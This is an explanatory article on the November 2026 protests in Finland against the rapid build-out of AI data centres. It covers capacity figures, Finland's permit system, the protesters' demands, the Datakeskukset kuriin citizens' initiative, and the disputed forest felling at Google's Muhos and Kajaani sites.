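# The Finnish protests against AI data centres of November 2026

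## What is being built in Finland, and who has to approve it?

In November 2026, protesters held a series of demonstrations in Finland against how fast technology companies are building large data centres there, many of them for artificial intelligence (AI). The biggest took place in Helsinki on 7 November, as part of a Europe-wide campaign. Companies have announced far more than they have built. Finnish law splits the approval of each site among several bodies, and none of them decides how much can be built overall.

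### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building or campus full of servers, which are computers that store and process data. The largest new ones exist mainly to train and run AI models. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so each site needs a cooling system. It also needs a high-capacity grid connection, usually through its own substation, and backup generators in case the grid fails. Most of the backup power at Finland's larger centres still comes from fossil fuel, according to *Datakeskusten faktat ja fiktiot* (Pervilä and Kangasharju, 2026), a University of Helsinki report on common errors in the data-centre debate.

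The usual measure of size is the megawatt (MW), the amount of electricity a site can draw at one moment. It is a ceiling. Use over time comes in terawatt-hours (TWh): 1,000 MW running for a full year makes 8.76 TWh. Finnish data centres used about 1.6 TWh in 2024, according to Metsähallitus' *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, a summary of national policy by the state forest enterprise. That works out at an average draw of roughly 180 MW. For 2025 the Finnish Data Center Association, FDCA (2025), put the power of the country's centres at 285 MW. Unless consumption leapt within a year, they were running well below their stated size. (Pervilä and Kangasharju treat the 285 MW as actual consumption, which the 2024 total makes doubtful.)

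Most of those centres were small. Pervilä and Kangasharju counted 17 private ones, averaging about 3 MW, and 14 that rent out space to several customers, averaging about 5 MW. Only two were much bigger, at around 80 MW each. Google owns the one in Hamina, on the south-east coast, and the cloud company Nebius owns the one in Mäntsälä. By June 2026 the largest planned project was 560 MW, according to *The data centre boom in Finland and its grid implications* (Manner, 2026).

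### Why developers choose Finland

Metsähallitus lists renewable energy, low electricity prices, a cool climate and advanced infrastructure as Finland's advantages. *Functional electricity infrastructure is the key to attracting investments to Finland*, by the lawyers Tarkiainen, Kaakkola and Pitkänen, adds good telecommunications, a stable security situation and a reasonable transfer tax.

Finland's cool climate lowers the cost of cooling data centres. Google cools its Hamina site, a converted paper mill, with seawater from the Gulf of Finland (Hong, 2026, *Meet the data center capital of Europe*). Operators also want long-term contracts with fossil-free electricity producers, and Finland has both wind power and nuclear plants. There is also plenty of land. In June 2026 Microsoft signed a preliminary agreement for about 190 hectares on the west coast while it was still applying for permission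 to build. TikTok is putting €1 billion into a second Finnish centre in Kouvola, partly to keep European users' data in Europe.

Many Finnish towns warm their buildings through district heating, a network of hot-water pipes, and a data centre can sell its waste heat to the network. The water leaving the servers is too cool to use directly, so it needs a heat-pump plant, which cost about €5 million in Hamina. Pervilä and Kangasharju describe this use of waste heat as still rather marginal. Google's Hamina centre meets the needs of about 2,000 heat users, and both Hamina and Mäntsälä have said that they need no more heat. A centre of 1 to 20 MW could be enough for smaller places. This weakens the heat argument for the very large sites planned in small northern municipalities, though it may hold in the Helsinki region, where Microsoft and the energy company Fortum expect to cover about 40 per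 cent of local district-heating demand.

### How much is planned, and how much exists

Critics of the boom most often cite the number of data centre plans. Sakari Bister said in an interview, The Break—Down's *Finland's Data Centre Protests* (2026), that more than 140 plans were public by September. Bister is an organiser of Datakeskukset kuriin ("Rein in the Data Centres"), the movement behind a citizens' initiative for stricter rules. In October, *Suomelta puuttuu datakeskushankkeiden kokonaiskuva*, by Männikkö (2026), a Social Democrat district chair, put the figure at 145.

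Only 23 large projects were under construction in October, and about as many were well advanced in planning, according to Evertiq's *Finland blir nytt nav för datacenter* (2026), which drew on the newspaper Vasabladet. If those projects are among the 145, about a hundred others are at an earlier stage. The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres also describes the overwhelming majority of Finnish projects as early-stage. Fifty data centres are in operation, with a combined 368 MW, according to Laine's *Datakeskukset tuovat talotekniikkaan kaivattua kasvua* (2026), an article for building-services contractors.

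As of 15 June 2026, Manner counted 7,777 MW of planned data centre capacity, 27 times the 285 MW he listed as operating. Of the planned capacity, 2,446 MW had an investment decision or a known start date by the end of 2027, 3,310 MW was in planning, and 2,020 MW had reached only the feasibility study stage.

The best source on projects that already hold a building permit is a study by VTT, the state-owned technical research centre. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) reported that if all of them go ahead, data centres will use 13 to 23 TWh a year by the end of 2030, an average draw of about 1,500 to 2,600 MW. Antti Poikola, who heads the industry association, expects capacity of up to 2,800 MW by 2030. These estimates are roughly similar to Manner's figure for decided projects, which gives them some support, but they are not fully independent because Poikola's association published the VTT study.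 The association's forecasts also change quickly. In September 2025 it expected 1,200 MW by 2030.

Pervilä and Kangasharju think almost all such sums are too high. Developers state the maximum power they might ever want, to avoid applying again for each extension. They apply early because large permits take a long time. Some apply in several countries for a project they will build in only one. Fingrid, which runs the national transmission grid, has received enquiries totalling more than 50,000 MW, while Finland's peak demand is about 15,000 MW. Finished centres also fill up slowly. The Hamina centre opened in 2011 and had reached 80 MW by 2025.

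Pure Data Centres Group has committed to only part of the campus it announced in Seinäjoki, in western Finland. The full campus would cost more than €7.5 billion and eventually reach 500 MW, but the initial pledge is €1.5 billion and 110 MW, according to ITPro's *Pure DC reveals plans for 550MW data center campus in Finland*. The project is also a reason not to read too much into Hamina's slow growth. The company says it has already leased out the whole first phase, which alone is bigger than anything that was running in Finland in 2025. The sceptics' case seems strong against the 7,777 MW figure and overwhelming against the 50,000 MW figure, but it is much weaker against the projects that have funding.

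The total investment in euros is less clear. A Chinese news report on the protests, 凤凰网's *欧洲多国爆发抗议，要求暂停数据中心建设* (2026), put Finnish projects at various stages of planning and construction at about €80 billion and attributed the figure to the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK). EK's own slides from February 2026, *Vihreissä investoinneissa takana ennätysvuosi* (Peljo and Heinonen, 2026), list €24.8 billion for data centres. Google's later announcement of €13 billion explains less than a quarter of the difference. Other new projects may explain the rest, since EK compiles its list from companies' announcements and includes projects at every phase. EK takes no responsibility for errors in the list.

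Projects that already have an investment decision are worth much less. In September, EK expected such green-transition and clean-energy projects worth almost €14 billion to be completed in 2027 and more than €15 billion in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *EK* (2026). Large data centres raise these figures, which also include power plants and other industry. VTT's range of €16.5 to €32 billion covers construction but excludes servers and other IT equipment.

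### Google's €13 billion

The largest single announcement came on 9 September 2026, when Google (2026) said it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland during 2027 and 2028. The investment, the company's largest single one in Europe, covers data centres, supporting infrastructure and partnerships in Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. 凤凰网 described the plan as an expansion of the existing centre plus two new ones, so one of the four municipalities may be getting something other than a data centre.

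In *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, Koley (2026), who runs Google's global infrastructure, ties the spending to demand for services such as Search, Maps and the AI model Gemini. He forecasts that construction will support more than 37,000 jobs nationwide and add €3.6 billion a year to Finland's GDP, and that "thousands" of permanent jobs will follow. He gives no method for these numbers. He also doesn't state the new centres' size in megawatts, so the announcement is hard to compare with Manner's count.

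The package includes new onshore wind power, a 94 MW battery and a 22-year agreement that supports extending the life of the Loviisa nuclear plant. It also provides €31 million over four years, about a quarter of one per cent of the total, for education and local growth in the four municipalities. This includes AI courses for more than 4,400 workers. Google also promised to restore forests and wetlands near its sites and to build trails, public saunas and fishing piers.

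### From a plot of land to a running site

By October 2026, the technical committee of Laihela, a municipality just outside Vaasa, had approved the lease of two plots in the Maunula industrial area to a property company, SR-Kiinteistöt, for a data centre. The matter then went to the municipal board. Evertiq reported that it was not yet clear who would run the data centre and that the local grid lacked the capacity for a project of that size.

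A project like this one still has a long approval process ahead. The table sets out the steps under Finland's general planning, building and environmental laws. A further appeal from any of the administrative courts goes to the Supreme Administrative Court, which must first give permission.

| Step | Who decides | When residents have a say | Where an appeal goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale or lease of municipal land | Municipal committee, board or council | No hearing required | The municipality itself for a review (except after a council decision), then the regional administrative court |
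| Zoning (local detailed plan) | Municipal council | While the plan is in preparation, and when the proposal goes on public display | Regional administrative court |
| Environmental impact assessment (EIA) | Finnish Supervisory Agency, which issues a conclusion and no permit | Twice: on the plan for the study and on the finished study | No separate appeal; objections go into an appeal against a later permit |
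| Environmental permit | Finnish Supervisory Agency, for large sites | After the agency publishes the application | Vaasa Administrative Court |
| Building permit | Municipal building-control authority | Neighbours can comment before the decision | Regional administrative court, usually after a review by the municipality |
| Grid connection | Fingrid or the local network company | No hearing on the contract | The Energy Authority, for the customer |

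**Land.** Any resident can challenge a municipality's decision to sell or lease land, but the court reviews only whether the decision was lawful, so it can't overturn one merely because the municipality got a bad deal. If a private owner sells the land, there is no public decision to challenge.

The detailed zoning plan sets what can be built on a plot and how much. This stage is probably residents' best chance to stop a project, since elected councillors can still refuse on policy grounds, but it can come too early for residents to use it. The plots in Laihela already carry building rights for 13,000 square metres. In Liperi, in eastern Finland, the municipality had zoned the Välikangas industrial area specifically to attract this kind of investment, according to Blackridge Research's *Scale42 Plans $936 Million AI Data Center in Finland, Europe*. The remaining steps there in spring 2026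 were a lease period for site surveys and votes in the municipal board and council. Bister complains that plans do not always go through the regular public comment process. Zoning that preceded the project may explain some of these cases.

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's effects on nature and people, which the law requires for certain large projects before work begins. The EIA Act of 2017 does not list data centres as such, but a centre can need an EIA for other reasons, for example if its backup generators have a combined fuel input of 300 MW or more, or if trees are permanently removed from a connected area of more than 200 hectares. The tree-removal threshold matters for forest sites such as Google's at Muhos. The authority can also require an EIA for a smaller project, case by case, if it is likely to have comparable effects.

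The developer first submits a programme for the study, then the study itself, and the public can comment on both. The Finnish Supervisory Agency (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto) ends the process by issuing a reasoned conclusion. This state authority began work on 1 January 2026 and took over these duties from regional offices. It cannot forbid the project at this point, but other authorities cannot grant the project's permits until the agency has issued its conclusion, and they must take it into account.

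**Environmental and building permits.** A site normally needs a state environmental permit once the combined fuel input of its generators reaches 50 MW. The agency looks at emissions, noise and the risk of pollution. If the project meets the requirements of the Environmental Protection Act, the agency must grant the permit, usually with conditions. It cannot refuse on the grounds that Finland has enough data centres. The municipality decides on the building permit in a similar way, mainly by checking whether the project complies with the detailed plan. Felling and earthworks in a zoned area can need a separate landscape-work permit, also from the municipality.

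**The grid** is the main constraint for many projects. According to Pervilä and Kangasharju, a data centre takes one or two years to build and a transmission line seven or eight. Since 2025, limits have applied to new connections above 10 MW around Helsinki, Turku and Tampere. In Laihela, Ossi Porri of SR-Kiinteistöt called electricity the most important open question.

Each decision in the table concerns a single site. The municipality that zones the land and issues the building permit is often also the seller, and it will collect the property tax. Laihela's director, Jari Rantala, acknowledged that the municipality's finances are weak and that even a few jobs would count. An EIA has to consider a project's combined effects with other projects, but its conclusion cannot block the project. The national roadmap says that Finland should attract "high-value" data centres, but it sets no limit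 on their number. As of July 2026, setting up a data centre did not require a separate state licence, according to Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi* (2026), although a draft law would introduce screening of foreign investors.

Männikkö, who says he does not oppose data centres, wants the state to commission an independent assessment of all the projects together before their number grows. Fingrid has the most complete view of them, because every large project needs the transmission grid. But it handles requests in order of arrival, without political guidance about which matter most, so a speculative data centre can be queued ahead of a smaller factory that is much more likely to be built.

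## What happened on 7 November 2026, and what did the protesters demand?

The organisers of the protests on Saturday 7 November also complained that no one was assessing the combined effects of the data centres. They said in a press release that companies were announcing new centres in quick succession, while the state and the municipalities had failed to develop rules at the same pace. Kaleva's *Datakeskuksien vastustajat osoittavat mieltä Oulussa ja useissa muissa kaupungeissa* (2026), a news-agency report from that morning, summarised the release and announced demonstrations in Helsinki, Oulu and several other towns.

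### The march in Helsinki

The Helsinki march started at Railway Square, next to the central station, passed Google's office on Arkadiankatu and ended at Parliament House. Police said it was peaceful, according to *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssi datakeskuksia vastaan* (2026), an article in Tiedonantaja, the newspaper of the Communist Party of Finland.

A coalition of groups and individual citizens organised the day's protests. It included Elokapina (the Finnish branch of Extinction Rebellion) and Metsäliike (a forest-protection movement). Luontoliitto, a youth nature organisation, issued its own statement, which Czinkóczi (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444.

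Elokapina's Saaga Veikkolainen said in the press release that Finland welcomes the technology giants with open arms and that they repay it by felling its forests illegally. The public then pays, in her account, through higher electricity bills and damaged nature. (Police were investigating the felling she meant, at Google's site in Muhos, but no court had ruled on it.)

Sommer Ackerman, who coordinates Luontoliitto's youth policy group, told the Finnish news agency STT that data centres need better regulation and said, "We haven't been asked anything." This is too strong if taken literally, because residents do get hearings on individual sites, but Finland has held none on how many data centres it wants. At Muhos, Google's contractors had cleared forest before the environmental impact assessment was finished, so some of the forest residents could have commented on was already gone.

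### How many people came

| Place on 7 November | Estimate | Who made it | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helsinki | about 1,300 | Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster | Bloomberg |
| Helsinki | about 1,500 | the organisers | Tiedonantaja |
| All of Finland | about 3,000 | the organisers | Tiedonantaja |
| Dublin, for comparison | about 2,000 | RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster | Bloomberg |

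Deccan Chronicle, among other outlets, published the Bloomberg report as *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). The two Helsinki figures differ by only about 15 per cent, which is close for estimates of a moving crowd, and it is safe to say that well over a thousand people marched.

The national figure is less reliable because only the organisers have estimated turnout outside Helsinki. It implies that about 1,500 people, half of the total, demonstrated in other towns. If the organisers overestimated turnout in those towns by as much as their Helsinki figure exceeds Yle's, the national total would be about 2,600.

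In Oulu, the largest city in northern Finland, protesters were due to gather in Franzén Park, apparently by the offices of the Finnish Supervisory Agency. One local grievance was the felling of forest for Google's data centre in neighbouring Muhos, which Oulu's newspaper, Kaleva, put at more than 300 hectares. Bloomberg, citing Yle, also mentioned "several smaller towns" without naming them. There seems to be no published turnout for Oulu or the smaller towns, and no report of what local issues people in the smaller towns were protesting about.

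### The demands, and what each would take

Tiedonantaja reports that the protesters wanted all data-centre projects frozen until the industry's regulation is in order. Czinkóczi describes the demand as an indefinite halt. The two accounts are compatible, since a freeze that lasts until Parliament has written new rules has no set end date.

Finnish authorities could not impose one under the present law, because they have to grant permits to projects that meet the legal requirements. Parliament would probably have to pass a temporary act. Municipalities could achieve part of this themselves by refusing to sell or zone land. They can already ban building in an area temporarily while they redraw its detailed plan.

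The reported wording does not specify which projects the freeze would cover. If it applied only to new projects, much of the 2,446 MW of capacity that by June already had an investment decision or a start date could go ahead. That total is more than eight times the capacity running in 2025. If the freeze also applied to the 23 large projects under construction, the state would be overriding permits on which companies have already spent money, and it could expect claims for compensation.

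**National coordination of permits** could be fairly modest. Without changing any law, the government could order a joint assessment of all the projects, as the Social Democrat Männikkö has proposed. A stronger version would let a state body refuse a site. Municipalities would then lose some control over zoning, and with it some of the income they are counting on from land sales and property tax.

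The draft law on screening foreign investors, which Ilkka-Pohjalainen reported in July, would do little to meet this demand, because vetting investors does not involve deciding how many data centres the country can supply with power.

The protesters demanded an overall cap on data centres, but their published demands give no number or unit. A limit on the number of data centres would treat a 3 MW site and a 560 MW site alike. A limit in megawatts would be easy to check at the permit stage, but projects that never get built could use up the allowance. A limit on electricity actually used would come closest to addressing the protesters' concerns, but nobody can measure that until a site is running.

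Someone would also have to decide who gets the allowance. If the state handled applications in the order they arrived, as Fingrid does with grid connections, early applicants would get it even if their plans were speculative.

The protesters wanted **heavy sanctions** for companies that destroy the environment. The maximum corporate fine in Finland stood at €850,000 for more than two decades, which is less than 0.01% of the €13 billion that Google plans to invest. A 2024 EU directive on environmental crime requires member states to allow much higher maximum fines for the most serious offences, and Finland had until May 2026 to comply. Meeting part of this demand may therefore depend on how Finnish prosecutors and courts use powers that EU law already requires.

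**Electricity.** The protesters' last main demand was that the state secure the supply of electricity and stop its price from rising. This demand had the most support in Parliament. In June, more than 100 of the 200 MPs signed a bill that would make data centres cover their consumption by building or buying new electricity production in Finland, according to Demokraatti's *Lakialoite* (2026).

The bill's author, Heikki Vestman, belongs to the prime minister's party, the National Coalition, and sees data centres as an economic opportunity. He argues that if they tie up existing power production for years, Finnish homes and businesses will pay higher prices. His bill would address that risk. The protesters wanted prices to stay where they are, which the bill couldn't guarantee because data centres are only one of the things that affect prices.

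### The citizens' initiative

The demands in the citizens' initiative, Datakeskukset kuriin, are more modest than the marchers' demands. Left Alliance municipal politicians from different parts of Finland started the initiative, according to KU (2026), a newspaper close to that party. They say they worry that Finland will become a resource store for foreign technology companies, with the profits going abroad and Finns paying for the damage.

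The protesters want Parliament to pass a law with two main parts. The first would set conditions and limits on connecting data centres to the grid and running them. Operators would have to take the grid's capacity into account, provide backup power and make use of their waste heat (Hämäläinen 2026, *Kansa vaatii sähkösyöppöjä datakeskuksia kuriin*). The second would charge data centres a fee to compensate for environmental harm and the resources they use. A fixed share would go directly to local communities and to restoring nature nearby.

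None of the initiative's reported terms would freeze projects or set a national maximum. The limits on grid connections might keep the total down in practice, depending on how strict Parliament made them. The fee does not appear among the marchers' main demands. It also conflicts somewhat with a freeze, because municipalities that earn money from data centres have a reason to want more of them.

The initiative collected signatures very quickly:

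| When, in September 2026 | Signatures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon of the 16th, less than a day after the launch | 10,000 | KU |
| Afternoon of the 17th | just over 36,000 | Hämäläinen |
| Morning of the 18th | 50,000 | Maaseudun Tulevaisuus |

The organiser Sakari Bister told The Break—Down that the initiative opened two days before news of the felling at Muhos broke. That puts the news at about 17 September, by which time at least 10,000 people had signed. The news may well have brought in many of the later signatures, but Google's announcement of 9 September, less than a week before the launch, is a likelier trigger for the first ones.

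Parliament has to take up an initiative if it gets 50,000 signatures and officials approve them, but can still reject it. Initiatives that MPs have not dealt with lapse at the end of the parliamentary term, and the next election is in April 2027, as Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan* (2026) pointed out. On the day of the march, the election was about five months away.

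Vestman and the initiative's founders both take Ireland as their model. Irish regulators set strict conditions for data centres that strain the grid, including having their own backup power and being able to adjust their consumption. The regulators did so after a rapid build-up of data centres, which the initiative says overloaded the grid and pushed up consumer prices.

Yet on 7 November about 2,000 people marched in Dublin because they thought the Irish rules too weak. According to Czinkóczi, they said that requiring new data centres to meet 80 per cent of their electricity needs from renewable sources was not enough, and they wanted no new ones until someone had properly assessed the full environmental and social effects. Ireland's build-up is much further along than Finland's. Data centres took 23 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, according to 凤凰网, while Hämäläinen's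 newspaper puts the Finnish share at about 2 per cent. Finland could therefore adopt Irish-style rules much earlier in its build-up than Ireland did, so the Irish protesters' complaints are not good evidence that such rules would fail in Finland.

### The European campaign

The marches in Dublin and Helsinki were part of the same campaign. Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of local democracy and climate groups, had called two days of action across Europe for 6 and 7 November. More than 100 organisations from 15 countries took part, according to 凤凰网. Turki (2026) described the two days of action as the first pan-European action of its kind in *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush*.

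The protests took place in the week of the US midterm elections, in which voters in several states backed local officials who had promised to stop or pause data centres. Euronews' *Protesters across Europe to call for freeze on energy-hungry data centres* (2026) presented the days of action as the American backlash spreading to Europe. That explanation fits the timing of the campaign better than it fits Finland, where tens of thousands of people had already signed the initiative in September. However, Bister says Finns had been following American stories about water use and noise.

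Many of the other protests took place on the Friday, including those in London, Vienna and Berlin. In Berlin, activists gathered outside two data-centre campuses in the Mariendorf district. The organisers called it the city's first protest against data centres and AI. Smaller groups protested in central Bristol, outside the parliament in Warsaw and on Zagreb's main square.

The protest in Amsterdam was much rougher than the one in Helsinki. About 500 demonstrators entered the construction site of a Microsoft data centre in the western port area, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. 凤凰网 reports clashes and one arrest, while Czinkóczi reports that police detained several people. Microsoft said it respects people's right to express their views peacefully but does not condone breaking the law or endangering others.

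The coalition wants an immediate moratorium on large data centres at local, national and European level, lasting until people have "democratically decided what is needed" for AI and data centres to serve the public. The Finnish freeze would end when Finland has proper rules, a condition a government could claim to have met. The European condition is vaguer, and its supporters could reasonably disagree about when it had been met. The European demand is also narrower than the Finnish one because it excludes small data centres.

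| | Finnish protesters, 7 November | Datakeskukset kuriin initiative | Stop Dirty Data Centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Freeze until rules are in order | None | Immediate moratorium on large data centres |
| Limit on growth | Cap on the total | Conditions and limits on grid connections | To be decided democratically during the pause |
| Who should act | The state, by coordinating permits | Parliament, by passing a law | Local, national and European leaders |
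| Companies' costs | Heavy sanctions for environmental destruction | A fee for harm and resource use | No specific charge |
| Electricity | Secure supply, no price rises | Secure supply at reasonable prices | Rising bills are one of the reasons given |

Stop Dirty Data Centres also gives a much longer list of reasons, including surveillance, military use, job losses, young people's mental health and the mining of minerals for computer chips. The main Finnish demands concern permits, nature and electricity, and would apply just as well to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI. Water pollution and noise, which Czinkóczi names as worries of the Dublin marchers, were not among these demands either.

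The Finnish groups seem to be fairly loosely linked to the coalition. The coalition lists events that others organise and takes no responsibility for them. Its website has the campaign's slogan in more than a dozen languages, including Breton, Scots and Welsh, but not in Finnish. The Finnish organisers appear to have taken the date and the call for a pause from the European campaign and added demands based on Finland's permit system.

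### From August to Independence Day

The first in a series of five protests against data centres in Finland took place on 29 August, eleven days before Google presented its plans.

On Monday 12 October, about 100 people gathered for an hour outside Google's Arkadiankatu office, which the November march later passed. Luontoliitto organised the protest over the clearing of forest for planned data centres in Muhos and Kajaani. The demonstrators called for stronger environmental laws and for companies to answer for the damage they do, according to Helsinki Times' *Protesters gathered outside Google's Helsinki office over data centre projects* (2026).

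Less than four weeks later, at least ten times as many people marched past the same office. Some of that increase probably reflects growing anger, but the two events were also very different. One organisation held the October protest on a working afternoon, while a coalition called the November march for a Saturday, with the backing of a European campaign. The demands also widened from the conduct of one company to the regulation of the whole industry.

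Bister, who is hardly a neutral observer, describes a movement that ranges from young art students in the city to older couples in rural eastern Finland, with dozens of local petitions and initiatives. 凤凰网 also reports that Finnish opinion is turning against data centres, but cites no poll. The signatures are better evidence of how widespread the concern is, because they show that at least 50,000 people wanted stricter rules. That is many more than have marched, but signing an initiative takes far less effort, and a signature doesn't show whether the person would support a freeze.

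The next large protest was in Helsinki on Sunday 6 December, Finland's Independence Day. The Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg arrived in Turku by ferry two days earlier, according to The New Finland's *Greta Thunberg arrives in Finland for Independence Day data centre protest* (2026). She joined the protest, according to the Russian news site Fontanka (2026).

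## Why did Google's sites at Muhos and Kajaani become the main target?

Muhos and Kajaani gave the protest movement its clearest case, though they did not start it. Finland's first data-centre protest took place on 29 August, almost three weeks before the felling at Google's two sites became national news. Google's contractors had cleared about 530 hectares of forest there before the environmental impact assessments (EIAs) were complete. At Muhos, felling continued after a state authority had replied in writing that the project needed an EIA. This loss of forest had already happened, whereas most arguments about data centres concern what might happen once a site is running.

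It is less certain that Google broke the law than many accounts suggest. No court has ruled on the felling, and the criminal investigation seems to be mainly about drainage.

### How Google came to the two sites

Muhos is a municipality of about 9,000 people, south-east of Oulu. *Näin Googlen hanke eteni Muhoksella* (Sivula, 2026) traces the project there back to the development of the national grid and the Pyhänselkä substation. In November 2024 the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, showed the newspaper Kaleva the future data-centre area near the substation. Land beside an existing substation is very attractive to developers because new transmission lines take so long to build.

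Google was secretive from the start. For months it did not tell the northern municipalities its name, and the leaders of Muhos nearly threw the company out of the municipal offices (Kallio, 2026, *Google tuli pohjoiseen niin salassa, että Muhoksen johto meinasi heittää yhtiön ulos*). Google works through a subsidiary, Tuike Finland, which *Mikä on Tuike Finland?* (Huoviala, 2026) describes as the local unit that operates its data centres in Finland. In early November 2026 Tuike was refusing all interview requests.

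Tuike signed a land-use agreement with Muhos worth €26 million, or nearly €3,000 per resident. In such agreements, a landowner typically pays towards the roads, pipes and other infrastructure that a new zoning plan requires.

The other site is in Otanmäki, a former mining village in the municipality of Kajaani. It is east of the village, between the Kokkola road and a railway, according to Kainuun ELY-keskus, the regional authority that handled the assessment at the time.

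Tuike had started an EIA at both sites well before the felling at Muhos began. The programme for Otanmäki, Sweco's *Palvelinkeskus, Kajaani-Otanmäki* (2025), is dated 25 June 2025. The regional authority, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus, announced the Muhos programme on 29 September in *YVA-kuulutus* (2025). Tuike had not yet made a final investment decision when the authority later commented on the Muhos programme.

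The Natural Resources Institute (Luonnonvarakeskus), a state research body, gave the size of both projects in *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025) and *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025), its comments on their environmental impact assessment programmes. Google confirmed the felled areas to the broadcaster Yle, as reported in Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026).

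| | Muhos | Otanmäki, Kajaani |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project area | about 571 hectares | 405 hectares |
| Planned data-centre buildings | 9 | 8 |
| Forest felled | 330 hectares | just under 200 hectares |
| Felled share of the project area | about 58 per cent | just under half |

### The felling, March to August 2026

The felling at Muhos began in March 2026, according to findings by the daily Helsingin Sanomat reported in Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026). In April Tuike asked the Finnish Supervisory Agency for a screening decision on whether the project needed an environmental impact assessment (EIA). If the agency had decided that it didn't, the authorities could have ruled on the permits without waiting for an EIA.

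The agency replied in May that it did not need to make a separate ruling. The project had to go through the normal assessment, partly because of the size of the felling area. Satellite data indicate that the felling continued until August.

Tuike says that in June the municipality's building-control authority confirmed that it had received the company's notice and that work could begin. By early August the company was doing preliminary earthworks, although the detailed plan for the area was not yet legally final. Kari (2026) reported in *Google aloitti maanrakennustyöt Muhoksen datakeskusalueella* that the administrative court had rejected a demand to stop the work. The refusal gave Google some justification for continuing at the time, but it was not a ruling that the work was lawful.

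Besides cutting trees, the contractors had by the autumn stripped topsoil, built site roads and storage areas, changed ditches and culverts, and put in stormwater drainage. This matters for the legal dispute because a stripped and drained site is much harder to restore than a felled forest, which can grow back if the owner replants it.

### How the felling became a scandal

Google presented its €13 billion investment at a press conference on 9 September. The event featured cardboard trees, the organiser Sakari Bister told The Break—Down. Eight days later Hanna Halmeenpää, board chair of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, told the news agency STT that she suspected illegal felling at both sites. The Finnish Supervisory Agency confirmed to STT that it was looking into this, according to Demokraatti's *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026). Google denied acting unlawfully, according to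 the headline of Kaleva's *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026) that afternoon.

On 18 September the agency asked Tuike, Muhos and Kajaani for explanations. Google happened to be holding a public meeting in Muhos that day. *Googlen datakeskustilaisuus veti väkeä Muhoksella* (Koskela and Virtanen, 2026) reports that the meeting drew a good crowd, but that Google's data-centre director, Jukka Vainonen, refused to comment on the felling.

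Ten days later STT and Helsingin Sanomat reported on Tuike's correspondence with the authorities. Helsingin Sanomat asked Sari Myllyoja, a unit head at the agency, whether Tuike had gone ahead without an EIA despite the agency's reply. "It does look a bit like that," she said.

The protesters could answer Google's denial by pointing to the agency's own letter. The denial might have been more convincing if the only evidence had been an environmental group's suspicion. The story also fitted the protesters' existing complaint that data centre companies in general were moving faster than the authorities could supervise them.

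### The request to stop work

Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026), the Finnish Supervisory Agency, told Tuike on 6 October to stop the preparatory work at both sites immediately, and by 23 October at the latest. The work could not resume until both EIAs were complete. The order covered felling, topsoil removal, digging, quarrying, crushing, moving earth, ditching and building site roads or storage areas. Tuike could continue planning, measurements, soil studies and other minor work that would be easy to reverse.

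This was a formal request (*kehotus*) based on section 32 of the EIA Act, although many news reports called it an order. The agency gave Tuike until 14 October to explain itself and say whether it would comply. If Tuike refused, the agency would consider enforcement proceedings, backed if necessary by a conditional fine, which a company pays only if it disobeys.

Tommi Muilu, head of the agency's environmental department, said it stepped in because the work had already caused changes that an EIA is meant to identify beforehand, and because continuing could narrow the choice of alternatives. For example, the Otanmäki programme included options to construct all eight buildings at once or one by one. Building them one by one could have left part of the forest standing for years, but contractors had already cleared almost half the site.

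Tuike seems to have complied. By mid-October, work at Muhos had stopped for what Sivula called an expensive winter break. On 26 October, Google's Antti Järvinen said that work there was now focused on managing water and that the company was taking daily samples (Lauronen, 2026, *Oulussa puhunut Google-pomo Antti Järvinen vakuuttaa yhtiön olevan tosissaan Muhoksella*).

### Which legal duty Google is said to have broken

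The felling at Muhos covered 330 hectares, above the EIA Act's 200-hectare threshold for permanent tree removal. Screening decisions are for projects that the Act does not automatically cover, which is probably why the agency told Tuike that there was nothing to decide separately.

Kajaani is a closer case. The felled area is just under 200 hectares. In mid-September the agency still had to check whether that crossed the threshold, and Google could argue that it did not. However, the whole Otanmäki project covers 405 hectares, and counting only the area felled so far would let any developer avoid an assessment by clearing a site in stages. Tuike had also already started an EIA there.

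Authorities cannot grant permits until the assessment is finished, but Google says it did not need a permit at this stage. It says it believed it could lawfully do the work on the basis of forest-use notifications under the Forest Act and section 109 of the Building Act. Forest owners routinely send these notifications to the Finnish Forest Centre, a state body, shortly before felling, and do not have to wait for a permit.

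If Google is right, an EIA does not restrict a developer until the first real permit application, by which time the forest may be gone. The agency's reading fits the purpose of the law much better. The Act implements an EU directive that requires countries to assess large projects before they give consent, and an assessment is of little use if the developer has already done much of the damage. Google's use of the Forest Act also looks weak, because that law mainly regulates forestry, where the owner normally has to grow new forest after a clear-cut, whereas Google planned to build on the land.

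Still, the agency has not issued a binding decision that the felling was illegal, so the illegality is only suspected until a court or authority rules. The Break—Down's introduction to its interview with Bister overstates the case by presenting it as established.

### The police investigation

The Oulu police were looking into the groundwork at Muhos by 7 October, according to Kaleva's *IL* (2026). This was still a preliminary inquiry to establish whether there was reason to suspect a crime. The police had received two requests for an investigation by the middle of the month and five by the end. Koskela (2026) reported on 22 October, in *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta*, that one came from the Finnish Supervisory Agency, which also demanded a more detailed water-management plan from the company.

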